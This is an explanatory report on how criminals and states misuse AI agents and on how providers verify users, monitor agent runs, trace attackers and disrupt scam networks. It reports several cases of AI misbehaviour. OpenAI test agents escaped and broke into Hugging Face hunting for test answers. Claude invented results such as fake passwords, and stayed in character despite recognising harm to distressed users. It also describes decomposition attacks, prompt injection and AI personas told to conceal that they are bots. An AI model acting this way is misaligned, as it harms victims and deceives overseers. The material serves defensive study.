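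The main privacy objection is that people shouldn't have to give a company images of their passport and face to use a chatbot. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported worries that the data might be used for other purposes. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and never to train models. An outside company, Persona, holds the images under contract and must delete them after set periods. These promises address the worry about training, but the stored passports could still leak, and Anthropic must still hand over data when the law requires it. Those risks are greater for a dissident with an honest reason for anonymity than for a fraudster who uses someone else's name.

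PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* notes that the July 2026 policy applies only to consumer plans, which also leaves a gap for business accounts. The hacktivist used keys that already belonged to other customers, so face checks on new subscribers would not have affected him.

### Trusted access for security and biology

Providers also use identity checks to grant trusted access, which relaxes the filters for people they have checked so that defenders blocked by ordinary safeguards can work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two, according to OpenAI's overview of the programme.

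| Level | Who can apply | What it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Identity or business check, secure login, frequently replaced keys |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Also proof of professional testing, background checks, company-controlled devices |
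| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Also proof of authority to test such systems, review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some models | For individuals: age 18 or over, paid plan, identity check, physical security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, specialised cyber models | Separate approval, stronger checks, access controls |

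Approved members still face some restrictions. Anthropic forbids extortion, the mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious aim. OpenAI applies its standard safeguards to Blue members on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Neither company lets members resell their access. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a member offers to clients and doesn't yet accept products whose customers can instruct the model themselves. The resale and client rules are meant to keep relays out of the programmes.

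Cybersecurity suits this approach because a reviewer can ask for evidence of permission. Professional testers have a contract or letter from the owner of the system they are testing. Anthropic asks smaller testing firms for these documents and for proof that the business has existed for at least a year.

Biology has no real equivalent. A laboratory can prove that it exists and employs virologists, but its paperwork may not show what the state that funds it will do with the results, as the dual-use cases showed. Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program and argues that safe access to its strongest biological capabilities needs institutional checks and stored records as well as filters. It says other companies have taken similar steps. OpenAI's usage policy allows case-by-case exceptions, with conditions on use, for approved partners whose otherwise forbidden work benefits society.

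The results so far are encouraging but indirect. In the eight months to August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have its strictest safeguards. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. The Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and turned instead to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because it judged their safeguards weaker. These cases suggest that restrictions on a model keep many people away from it, though some go elsewhere. They don't show how well the programmes screen applicants, and they would not include an impostor whom nobody noticed.

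### Who gets left out, and who gets in anyway

Trusted access can exclude competent people who lack the right credentials, and a self-taught defender at a small charity may be one of them. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours later. It judged that early approvals favoured people with public work tied to an organisation, such as conference talks or published discoveries.

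Anthropic has since opened its lowest level to independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software. It aims to decide on those applications within two days, and people it rejects can apply again after a week. Two days is fine for planned work but too long during a break-in, so a security team should apply before it needs access. Hugging Face similarly advised defenders to have a local model ready. The offer also doesn't help people on the free plan or in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Individuals can't reach the higher levels at either company, however skilled they are. That restriction seems reasonable for the most dangerous capabilities, but harder to defend for routine malware analysis.

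Thieves may also steal someone else's verified identity. The group that wanted the unreleased Claude model had done this on other services by tricking people into completing genuine identity checks and then using their verified sessions. A check at sign-up proves that the right person was present that day, but not who uses the account later. Verified accounts also become more valuable to steal as they unlock more capabilities.

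Both companies have responded by protecting the account after the identity check. OpenAI began its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and soon added further levels of verification, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now requires individual members to have a physical security key, a small device that a thief can't copy remotely. Members who don't comply fall back to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys on 15 December 2026, even at its lowest level, so a stolen key will be useful for less time.

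These measures work against a remote thief but not against a willing accomplice. A hybrid actor includes at least one person, who can use their own face, passport and security key on behalf of the others. Background checks and limits on the number of users reduce this risk at companies. For individual customers, the provider has to monitor account use after approval.

### What providers keep and what they share

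A provider needs records to watch an account over time. Some business customers pay for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their requests and answers. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. The platform that served virologists used it to hide what they were doing, and after the bans its customers still reached Claude through partners with the same arrangement. A filter can still block a request as it arrives, but the provider can't later connect that request with others.

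Anthropic requires data retention in its cyber programme, with exceptions for some organisations that use the programme only for their own work. It is also preparing a system that will let eligible customers store the records in cloud infrastructure they control. This would reduce the amount of sensitive material Anthropic holds, but its investigations would depend on the access each customer allows. OpenAI treats zero retention separately from approval, and requires an additional safety process when customers combine zero retention with its most specialised cyber model.

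Even complete records cover only one company's part of an operation. The dating-app network used Claude for conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to edit pictures. Anthropic informed the other providers and gave Apple and Google details that could help them find the apps in their stores.

Warnings have also led directly to bans. OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to its platform after earlier enforcement. The tip led Anthropic to an account in Kenya used to write batches of 50 political posts designed to look like the views of ordinary citizens. Anthropic found no sign that the posts had reached real people beyond the network. Without the tip, it might have taken the user for a marketing worker with strong opinions, because the same user wrote advertisements for shops in the same way.

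If a ban at one company also alerts the others, the actor will find it harder to open a new account at any of them. But mistakes spread too, and an honest researcher could lose access to several models because one reviewer misread her work. Companies can limit this risk by sharing the evidence, such as website addresses and patterns of behaviour, and each deciding for itself whether to ban the account. Anthropic did this in the Kenyan case, investigating before it banned anyone. Its partners still have no account to close if the actor runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

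## Monitoring AI agents when a person is directing them

Once someone has an account, the provider can still monitor what an agent does through that account. An agent that works for hours leaves far more to examine than a single exchange does.

### What a monitor reads and how it scores a run

A monitor is usually another AI model that reads all or part of the record of an agent's run and rates how suspicious it looks. The record is a long list of messages containing the user's instructions, the agent's replies, each use of a tool (such as running a command, opening a web page or sending an email) and what the tool returned. Some monitors also read the agent's written reasoning.

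*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by what information it receives, how often it gives a score and how it calculates the score. The paper's monitors score suspicion from 1 to 10 and flag a run the first time the score reaches a set threshold. Suppose the five messages in a run score 2, 3, 3, 6 and 9. A threshold of 8 would flag the run at the fifth message, a threshold of 6 at the fourth and a threshold of 3 at the second, but a threshold of 3 would also flag many harmless runs.

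Timing matters because stolen data can't be taken back. In one of Pramod and colleagues' examples, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. They call the span from message 25 to message 68 the harm window, and count a flag as well timed only if it falls within it. A flag at message 1 would stop an agent that has done nothing wrong yet, and one at message 71 would come after the data had been sent.

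One study tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts containing two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished harmful runs from harmless ones well, scoring 0.95 for decomposition and 0.99 for injection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on injection.

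However, every set-up timed its flags poorly on decomposition attacks, raising them too early or too late, even though the typical harm window lasted ten messages, compared with two for injections. An injected instruction makes the agent do something its user never asked for, and the monitor can detect that mismatch. In a decomposition attack, the agent does what its user wants throughout, which is also how a hybrid actor works.

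Real cases are probably even harder. A single model wrote the agent's side of these transcripts and simulated many of the tool results, and in every harmful transcript the agent at some point commits to something harmful. The agent that built the holiday-house website never does, so its log has no harm window.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Pramod and colleagues allow a monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless runs. That rate is reasonable for comparing monitors but far too high for a provider to use. If 100 runs in a million are harmful and the monitor catches 90 of them, it could also flag almost 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be real. A provider has to raise the threshold and miss more harmful runs, or use further automated checks to filter the flags before people see them.

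### A disobedient agent or a harmful user

Developers built much of today's agent monitoring to catch AI systems that misbehave on their own, rather than at a person's direction. OpenAI runs a monitor of this kind on the coding agents its own staff use. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, reading the agent's tool use and reasoning. It looks for behaviour that seems inconsistent with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules, gives each case a category and severity level, and passes suspicious cases to people.

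A monitor for misbehaviour checks whether the agent departs from its user's wishes, while a monitor for misuse checks whether those wishes are acceptable. Four invented cases show how the two checks can give different results.

| Case | Does the agent depart from its user's wishes? | Are the wishes acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| A landlord asks for a listing and the agent writes it | No | Yes |
| A landlord asks for a listing and the agent also sends his customers' card details to a stranger | Yes | Yes |
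| A fraudster says that the house does not exist and the agent writes the listing | No | No |
| A fraudster says that the house does not exist and the agent refuses | Yes | No |

An obedient agent working for a criminal passes the check for misbehaviour and should fail the check for misuse. A provider that checked only for misbehaviour would find nothing wrong with the fraudster's agent, because it follows its user's instructions. Taken literally, the misbehaviour check would also count the refusal in the last row as a fault. OpenAI's monitor avoids this by also applying company rules, which take priority over a user's wishes.

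Checking for misbehaviour makes sense inside a company, where the employer knows roughly what its staff are trying to do. Research on AI control, which studies how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its operators, makes the same assumption. Pramod and colleagues point out that this research treats the agent as the only source of harm. A provider that sells agents to the public can't assume that the agent is the only source of harm.

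Checking for misuse is harder than checking whether the agent followed the user's wishes. The log usually contains those wishes, but the standard for judging whether they are acceptable has to come from elsewhere. The provider must write down in advance what counts as harmful, and Pramod and colleagues concede that any such list is incomplete. The monitor must also infer what the user wants, and users can lie. If the fraudster doesn't mention the house, the check for misuse passes him too.

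Still, a log of actions lets the monitor compare a user's stated purpose with what the agent has done, which a filter on a single request cannot do. A user may call an intrusion a security test, but that becomes less plausible once the agent starts sorting a stranger's stolen mail by its value to a government. The longer an agent works towards a harmful goal, the fewer innocent explanations fit everything it has done. The monitor has to remember earlier steps to benefit from this, and a longer memory may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that only saw more history missed it, and the only one that caught it kept track of suspicious signs as they built up.

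### What 832 banned accounts had in common

Guru and colleagues' analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned is the largest public study of what attackers do with agents. They found 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques in the standard catalogue. Four in five accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands as well as write them. Agent use was so common that it did not distinguish dangerous accounts from the rest.

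The accounts mostly used Claude for preparation. About 67% used it to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines in a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and moving between machines was the strongest predictor of a high score among the techniques. That may be partly because the score depends on how harmful the requested work is.

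The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Over the same period, finding valid user accounts inside a victim's network became 8.9% more common, and phishing became 8.6% less common. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are using AI for later and riskier stages of their work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. If Anthropic became better at spotting intrusions in progress, the banned accounts would look more dangerous even with no change in what attackers do.

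Two familiar signs of a dangerous attacker, technical skill and the number of techniques used, were only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score. The correlation was 0.28 for skill and 0.27 for the number of techniques, so they account for only about 8% and 7% of the variation, respectively. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. An investigator would once have taken 16 techniques as a sign of a trained team, but one beginner with an agent can now use that many.

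Cisco Talos came to nearly the opposite view about skill. Its researchers collected records that AI tools had left on attackers' machines and found that a person's existing ability largely determines what they can achieve with the tools. Beginners could get somewhat functional programs but could not improve or repair them, while experts built very effective platforms. One beginner wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object strongly only after delivering the basic version, and from then on he had to argue with it over every repair.

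The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Guru and colleagues scored how worrying each use of the model was, and they state that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Talos looked at how good the results were. A beginner and an expert can both let an agent act on its own inside a network they have broken into and get similar risk scores, though the expert will probably get more out of it. Clumsy instructions are therefore no reason for a monitor to dismiss an account, although the attacker's skill still matters a good deal to the victim.

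### What the risk score adds up

Guru and colleagues add the three parts of the score, whereas cyber risk formulas traditionally multiply their parts. Adding changes which accounts reviewers look at first. In this invented example, each part runs from 0 to 10.

| Account | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A curious beginner whose experiment produces a self-spreading attack program | 0 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 0 |
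| A criminal with working malware and no known victim | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| A skilled intruder who uses the model only to tidy his notes | 9 | 0 | 7 | 16 | 0 |
| A middling criminal with several victims | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 |

Multiplying would send reviewers only to the last account. Adding keeps the criminal in the second row near the top of the list, and reviewers would also still see the beginner, whose program could do damage whatever he intended.

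Adding the scores, however, gives the intruder who only has the model tidy his notes the same total as the criminal whose malware it helped to write, although the model contributed nothing to the intrusion. A hybrid actor needs contributions from both the person and the AI, so a provider looking for one could multiply just the scores for the threat profile and the model's contribution. The four accounts would then score 0, 64, 0 and 25, with only the two in which the model gave real help for a harmful purpose scoring above zero. The sum is a sensible way to decide whom to investigate, but it doesn't measure how much the person and the AI achieved together.

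### Who did what in two espionage campaigns

The espionage campaign with the maximum risk score but an ordinary number of techniques became public in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with several copies of the model working in groups.

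The people chose the targets and then approved the important steps: moving from scouting to breaking in, using stolen passwords, and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes.

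The group needed these reviews because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work.

A monitor for misbehaviour might have caught the invented passwords, because the operators did not want them, but it would not have flagged the break-ins, which they did want. The operators made misuse harder to detect by lying about who they were and using a framework that gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate alone. The campaign's sustained activity finally exposed it. At its peak, it made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type them. Anthropic then took ten days to map the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

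In the other campaign, people were even less involved in the daily work. Anthropic calls the actor GTG-20006 and considers its activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. The actor targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

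GTG-20006's agents handled most stages of the operation. They also checked whether security products had begun to recognise the group's malware and reworked it if they had. Defenders used to slow attackers down by publishing new ways to detect their tools, because the attackers then had to pay programmers to rebuild the tools. Anthropic argues that the extra work now falls on defenders, who have to keep up with agents.

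The two campaigns left different traces of human intent. In the Chinese campaign, a person returned at every important decision, so an investigator could find approvals throughout the record. In the Russian campaign, the operators mainly revised the agents' instruction files from time to time, so much of their intent was in those files. A monitor that reads one run at a time would mostly see an agent following its standing instructions correctly. It would be better to monitor the instructions and how they change, because that is where people were still involved.

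### Attacks that run unattended

A year after the Chinese campaign, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported an attack in which no one approved any step. Google's analysts believe it was the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end, with no human in the loop at any stage of the intrusion, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

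Google named the system "exploit_agent". It monitors security updates to widely used software, infers from each update which weakness the vendor fixed, and attacks systems that have not installed it yet. Data on one of the attackers' servers pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Earlier reports from Google had mostly described attackers who used AI to speed up work that people still directed. A few weeks before, CyberInsider had covered an intermediate case, in which a criminal used several agents to build and launch a large password theft in under six hours.

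"Without a human in the loop" describes only the intrusion. Before it began, somebody assembled the system, connected it to AI models and decided to let it run. One of the system's files has instructions for where the user should enter the keys for those models. The people and the software still form a hybrid actor, even though the people did their part in advance.

This leaves a provider with only the agent's actions, without the approvals and follow-up questions that might have revealed a purpose. The system combined leading commercial models with models on the attackers' own machines, so a provider's log would contain only the tasks that reached its own model. The keys may also belong to someone else, as with the French-speaking hacktivist.

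Automation did make the attackers easier to notice. Google found that automated tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. Many also fail. After the developers of the programming language PHP repaired two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, and most did not work. Google also counted 22 flaws in August that attackers had exploited before the vendor knew of them, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. That count does not show how many AI had found.

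### What providers' reports can't show

Nearly everything known about these divisions of labour comes from companies describing attackers they caught. The 832 accounts include only those that Anthropic detected, banned, and knew enough about to match their actions to the catalogue. An attacker who gave Claude a few dull tasks and did the rest elsewhere would go undetected. A percentage such as 56% therefore can't be generalised from these accounts to all attackers.

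Anthropic also sees only how its own models are used. It expects that attackers use other leading models in the same way, which is plausible, but its records can't confirm this. Anthropic devised the risk score, applied it and chose which results to publish, and no outsider has repeated the scoring on the same accounts. The telecoms company Verizon included some of the results in its yearly data breach report, but it used Anthropic's analysis, so the report is not independent confirmation.

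Companies also have a commercial interest in reporting these attacks. SANS Internet Storm Center, writing about OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, warned that such disclosures "double as capability marketing", since breaking into a company shows that a model is powerful. The same caution applies to Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic based that estimate on the speed and volume of requests in its own logs, which would not include time the spies spent planning away from the keyboard.

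Other sources help to some extent. In July 2026, Microsoft independently described the method that GTG-20006 used to steal data from hotel guests, which supports that part of Anthropic's account. Google draws on its work with hacked organisations, so it can find operations that never used its own models. Talos's evidence comes from attackers who left their records exposed, so it probably over-represents careless ones. All of these sources would miss a careful attacker who ran models on their own machine and whose victims never noticed.

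### What the victim can tell

The victim of an attack sees only what arrives at its own systems, not the attacker's conversation with the model. Hugging Face could tell from this that an autonomous agent had broken in. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent took 17,600 actions, most of which failed. A person probably would not have made so many failed attempts so quickly. According to Hugging Face's later analysis, quoted in Willison (2026), a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, and the main difference was the agent's speed.

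Speed shows whether a person or an AI carried out the steps, but not who wanted them done. When Hugging Face first disclosed a break-in by an AI agent, it referred to an attacker and said it did not know whether the agent used a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement. The intruders were OpenAI's test agents, which had escaped and were looking for the answers to their test.

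This was misbehaviour by the agents. OpenAI's testers wanted them to solve the test and had not asked them to attack another company, so a check on the testers' intentions would have found nothing wrong. To Hugging Face, the attack looked the same as a crime. Fortune reported that the agent issued every destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. That might have hinted that no criminal was behind the attack, though a careful attacker might do the same to avoid setting off an alarm.

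Victims can learn more about an attacking agent if they prepare. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that look valuable to an attacker but require some interaction first, such as a short written explanation of a change. Models differ in wording and in the details they include, so the text helps to identify which one wrote it. Across 15 candidate models, the method identified the right one about 90% of the time, compared with about 7% by guessing. In a separate test with four possible types of scaffolding around the model, it identified the right one 92% of the time.

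Some agents gave the name of their model when a decoy asked for it. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name, that answer became unreliable, but the models' writing was still useful evidence of which model was running. The tests used a known list of candidate models, and a real attacker might use one that is not on the list, or several at once.

Even a perfect system for identifying AI agents would identify the software but not who was using it. Investigators used to infer something about who was behind an attack from its quality, because only well-funded groups could afford the best work. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of who is behind an operation. Google's analysts attributed an automated attack they studied to Russian speakers based on Russian-language comments in the code, but did not name a group or a state. Such comments are weak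 evidence, since anyone can have a model write them in Russian.

A victim might also look for pauses. If a person approves each important step, as in the Chinese campaign, bursts of activity should alternate with gaps of a few minutes. But an agent can also pause because a provider has limited its requests or a program is slow to finish. A lack of pauses would not mean that nobody was in charge either, since the people behind exploit_agent had made their decisions beforehand.

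In the Hugging Face case, the question was settled by records from OpenAI, the agents' provider. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the break-in to 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July, then connected it with the break-in and told Hugging Face the next day. For about a week, Hugging Face had evidence of the harm and OpenAI had evidence of what the agents' users had asked for, but neither company knew about the other's evidence.

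A victim of a hybrid actor has to match its own logs against a provider's in the same way, but first has to work out which provider to ask. Identifying the provider may be the most practical use of Pasquini and colleagues' method. A victim who knows that the intruder was probably a particular company's model can send that company the times and commands from its logs, and the company can look for the account that issued them. If the intruder was an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer, no provider has matching logs.

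## Fraud carried out by people and AI together

Unlike victims of a computer break-in, who have server logs to compare with a provider's, scam victims usually have only a chat history and a bank statement. They often don't know that AI was involved.

### Contact, emotion and payment

OpenAI finds that scams typically go through three stages. Scammers contact a target (the "ping"), stir up an emotion such as love, greed or fear (the "zing"), and then ask for money (the "sting"). At each stage, people and AI divide the work differently, and different outsiders have a chance to notice the scam.

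In February 2026, OpenAI described a scam it named "Date Bait", which very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers bought social media advertisements for an invented dating and escort service, Klub Romantis, and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. They used ChatGPT to write the text. Men who clicked reached a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which offered a menu of women and relationships and sent them to Telegram. The social media company was best placed to notice the scam at this stage because it had the advertisement, the advertiser's account and the link.

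In the emotional stage, some Telegram replies came from software connected to OpenAI's models and others from workers who typed requests into ChatGPT. The "receptionist" became more explicit and invited the man to a dating platform, where AI-generated announcements congratulated imaginary clients on their prizes. A "mentor" then took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pushed him through a series of increasingly expensive "missions". Telegram could see the accounts, while OpenAI could see the requests sent to its models.

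At the payment stage, the scammers invented final fees, such as a "verification deposit", and blocked the victim once he had sent as much as he could. ChatGPT did mostly clerical work, producing daily reports that listed how much the scammers hoped to extract from each target. Banks and digital wallet companies could see the transfers but not why the victim was sending the money.

The office work revealed more about the operation than the flirting did. Workers used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff and to track each department's performance. Some users identified themselves as scam workers, including one who gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice. OpenAI thinks the network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggest that it took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify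 this, and staff may exaggerate their results to their bosses.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network that probably worked in or around Poipet, another centre of the Cambodian scam industry. The network ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time and often combined them. For example, an operator might build trust as a romantic partner and then recommend investing in cryptocurrency or gold. Its operators used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to make images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens. A provider that looked for one kind of scam could easily miss the switch to another.

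OpenAI found the Poipet network after a lead from WhatsApp. It then found records of workers' debts and fines, and references to escape attempts, which suggest that some of the people sending the messages were captives. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but here too OpenAI could not confirm the losses.

### Three AI personas to every paid human

AI dealt with the customers in the dating-app network that Anthropic shut down, as it did in the holiday-house fraud. The actor, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001, was an app studio in China. It used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to pose as most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human.

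Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of roughly 500 per persona and at most 94 per person. Matching that volume without AI would have taken about 350 people, each sending one message a minute for eight hours every day.

Users in the United States swiped through a feed where about three in four profiles were Claude and the rest were real people. Matches and messages used up a quota, which users bought coins to refill. The studio's software also generated fake likes and visitors, played recorded video when no real person was free, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

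The real people were gig workers, whom the studio paid per message, video call and social media follow. A small model from another company suggested three replies for the worker to choose from, and tapping one stopped Claude from sending its own.

These workers made the rest of the feed believable. If a suspicious user asked five randomly chosen matches for a video call, the chance that at least one was a real person was 1 − 0.75^5, or about 76%. After one real call, the whole app looks genuine, and matches who make excuses seem shy rather than artificial. The workers could not have kept thousands of conversations going without Claude, which could not have appeared on camera itself.

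Nearly every exchange looked like ordinary role-play. Companion apps also give a model a name and personality and tell it to stay in character, but their users know they are talking to software. GTG-15001's users didn't, and this difference was in the apps' advertising rather than in the chats. The studio did instruct the personas never to admit they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or calls, which is a warning sign of fraud but not proof.

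Refusal training sometimes failed even when Claude had the context it needed to refuse. In a small number of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some in which users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

The studio also spread the work across several companies. The table shows what each party could see, based on Anthropic's description.

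| Party | What it could see | What it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The personas' instructions and conversations | What the apps promised users and charged them |
| Provider of the small model | Suggested replies, ratings of faces, checks on photos and voices | The AI personas in the same feed |
| Provider of the image model | Requests for profile pictures | How the apps used the pictures |
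| Apple and Google | The apps, their listings and purchases through the store | The conversations and any payments outside the store |
| Payment companies | Purchases by many customers | Who or what the customers were talking to |
| Gig workers | Their own chats and calls | How the other profiles worked |
| Users | Profiles, messages and charges | Which profiles were real |

The advertising promised real people, while the instructions to the personas told them to hide that they weren't real. Those two texts would have exposed the deception without anyone reading a private conversation. Apple and Google could read the advertising, and Anthropic could read the instructions. Anthropic also had to work out that many throwaway accounts belonged to one customer, because the studio reached Claude through relays.

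### Whether people and AI persuade better together

The clearest comparison of people, AI and the two combined is now dated. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, who expected targeted marketing emails and did not know the study was about phishing. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of email and recorded who clicked the link.

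Ordinary spam got 12% of recipients to click. An email written by human experts got 54%, as did emails that AI researched and wrote by itself. AI emails that a person could correct got 56%. In the terms used for uplift trials, H (human experts) and AI (AI alone) are both 54 and HAI (the two together) is 56, so U and S are both about 1.04. Each group had about 25 people, so the two-point difference amounts to less than one person.

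However, the AI wrote to each recipient about their own work, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group of recipients. The trial therefore doesn't show how well the experts would have done if they had researched each person.

When Heiding and colleagues researched and wrote personal emails by hand for four targets, each took about 34 minutes. When AI did this work and a person checked and corrected it, each email took the person 2 minutes 41 seconds, so one person could prepare about 12 times as many in a day. Full automation took no human time and cost about four cents an email. A test of persuasiveness alone would have found almost no uplift, because most of the uplift came from the number of people a scammer could reach.

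Later models may be more persuasive too. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people rated how suspicious emails seemed. Participants who saw real phishing emails aimed at particular people rated them 1.61 points more suspicious than harmless ones, while those who saw AI-written phishing emails rated them 0.36 points less suspicious. But people paid to rate emails may respond differently when dealing with a full inbox. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), which varies how much workplace detail an AI-written email contains, has a similar limit because it measures "click intention" with a survey. It also describes earlier findings on AI's persuasiveness as mixed.

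Romance scams take weeks, so a single email models them poorly. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, mainly running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the volunteers thought both were people. Each partner followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks, without the romance, and on the last day asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

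The AI partner persuaded ten volunteers (46%), and the human partner persuaded four (18%). Volunteers also said they trusted the AI more, and they sent it at least 70% of their messages. Several described it as a good listener. Some suspected it was software, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses.

There are reasons to discount the size of that gap. The human partners had six hours of training and did the job as part of their normal duties, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss a quota. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have preferred one. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. The trial does show that an AI system from early 2025 could pass as a person for a week, with volunteers who were probably more used to technology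 than most scam victims.

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds, most of them survivors of trafficking. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that ChatGPT was part of daily work. Workers used it to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies from the chat history. Scam compounds thus operate with people and AI working together, but Gressel and colleagues did not test that combination.

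Managers kept the last stage for senior staff because it is short and needs improvisation, and a mistake can waste weeks of preparation. Insiders also said that trafficked workers still cost less than a model's output, which is one reason automation has been slow.

In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on contacting victims and gaining their trust. If AI let each of them handle five times as many conversations, the division could reach the same number of victims with 13% + 87%/5, or about 30%, of its staff, roughly 90 people. Even if AI took over every conversation, about 39 people would remain to run the operation, take the payments and launder the money. A raid on a compound would catch far fewer workers, but investigators could still look for the people who handle the money.

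Content filters do little to catch romance-scam conversations. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-scam dialogues, stopping before any request for money, and ran them through tools from Meta, OpenAI and Google. None of the tools correctly identified any of them. Meta's tool caught 97.6% of tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands, so it missed the romance scams because they contained nothing threatening.

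They suggest following the whole relationship instead, looking for quick intimacy that turns into talk of investment. This would help against a scam that runs on one model from start to finish, but less against the compounds, where a senior worker often takes over before money comes up and the provider may never see the conversation turn to investment.

### What the loss figures can attribute to AI

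The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts reported losses from internet crime at $20.9 billion for 2025, 26% more than the year before. It counts 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with reported losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
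| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Fake employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The true share of scams that involve AI is almost certainly higher than these figures. Victims can report only what they noticed, which might include a fake video of a celebrity but not a love letter translated by AI. The FBI concludes from the figures for investment fraud that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. If compounds everywhere use ChatGPT as the insiders describe, the true share for romance scams must be far above 2%.

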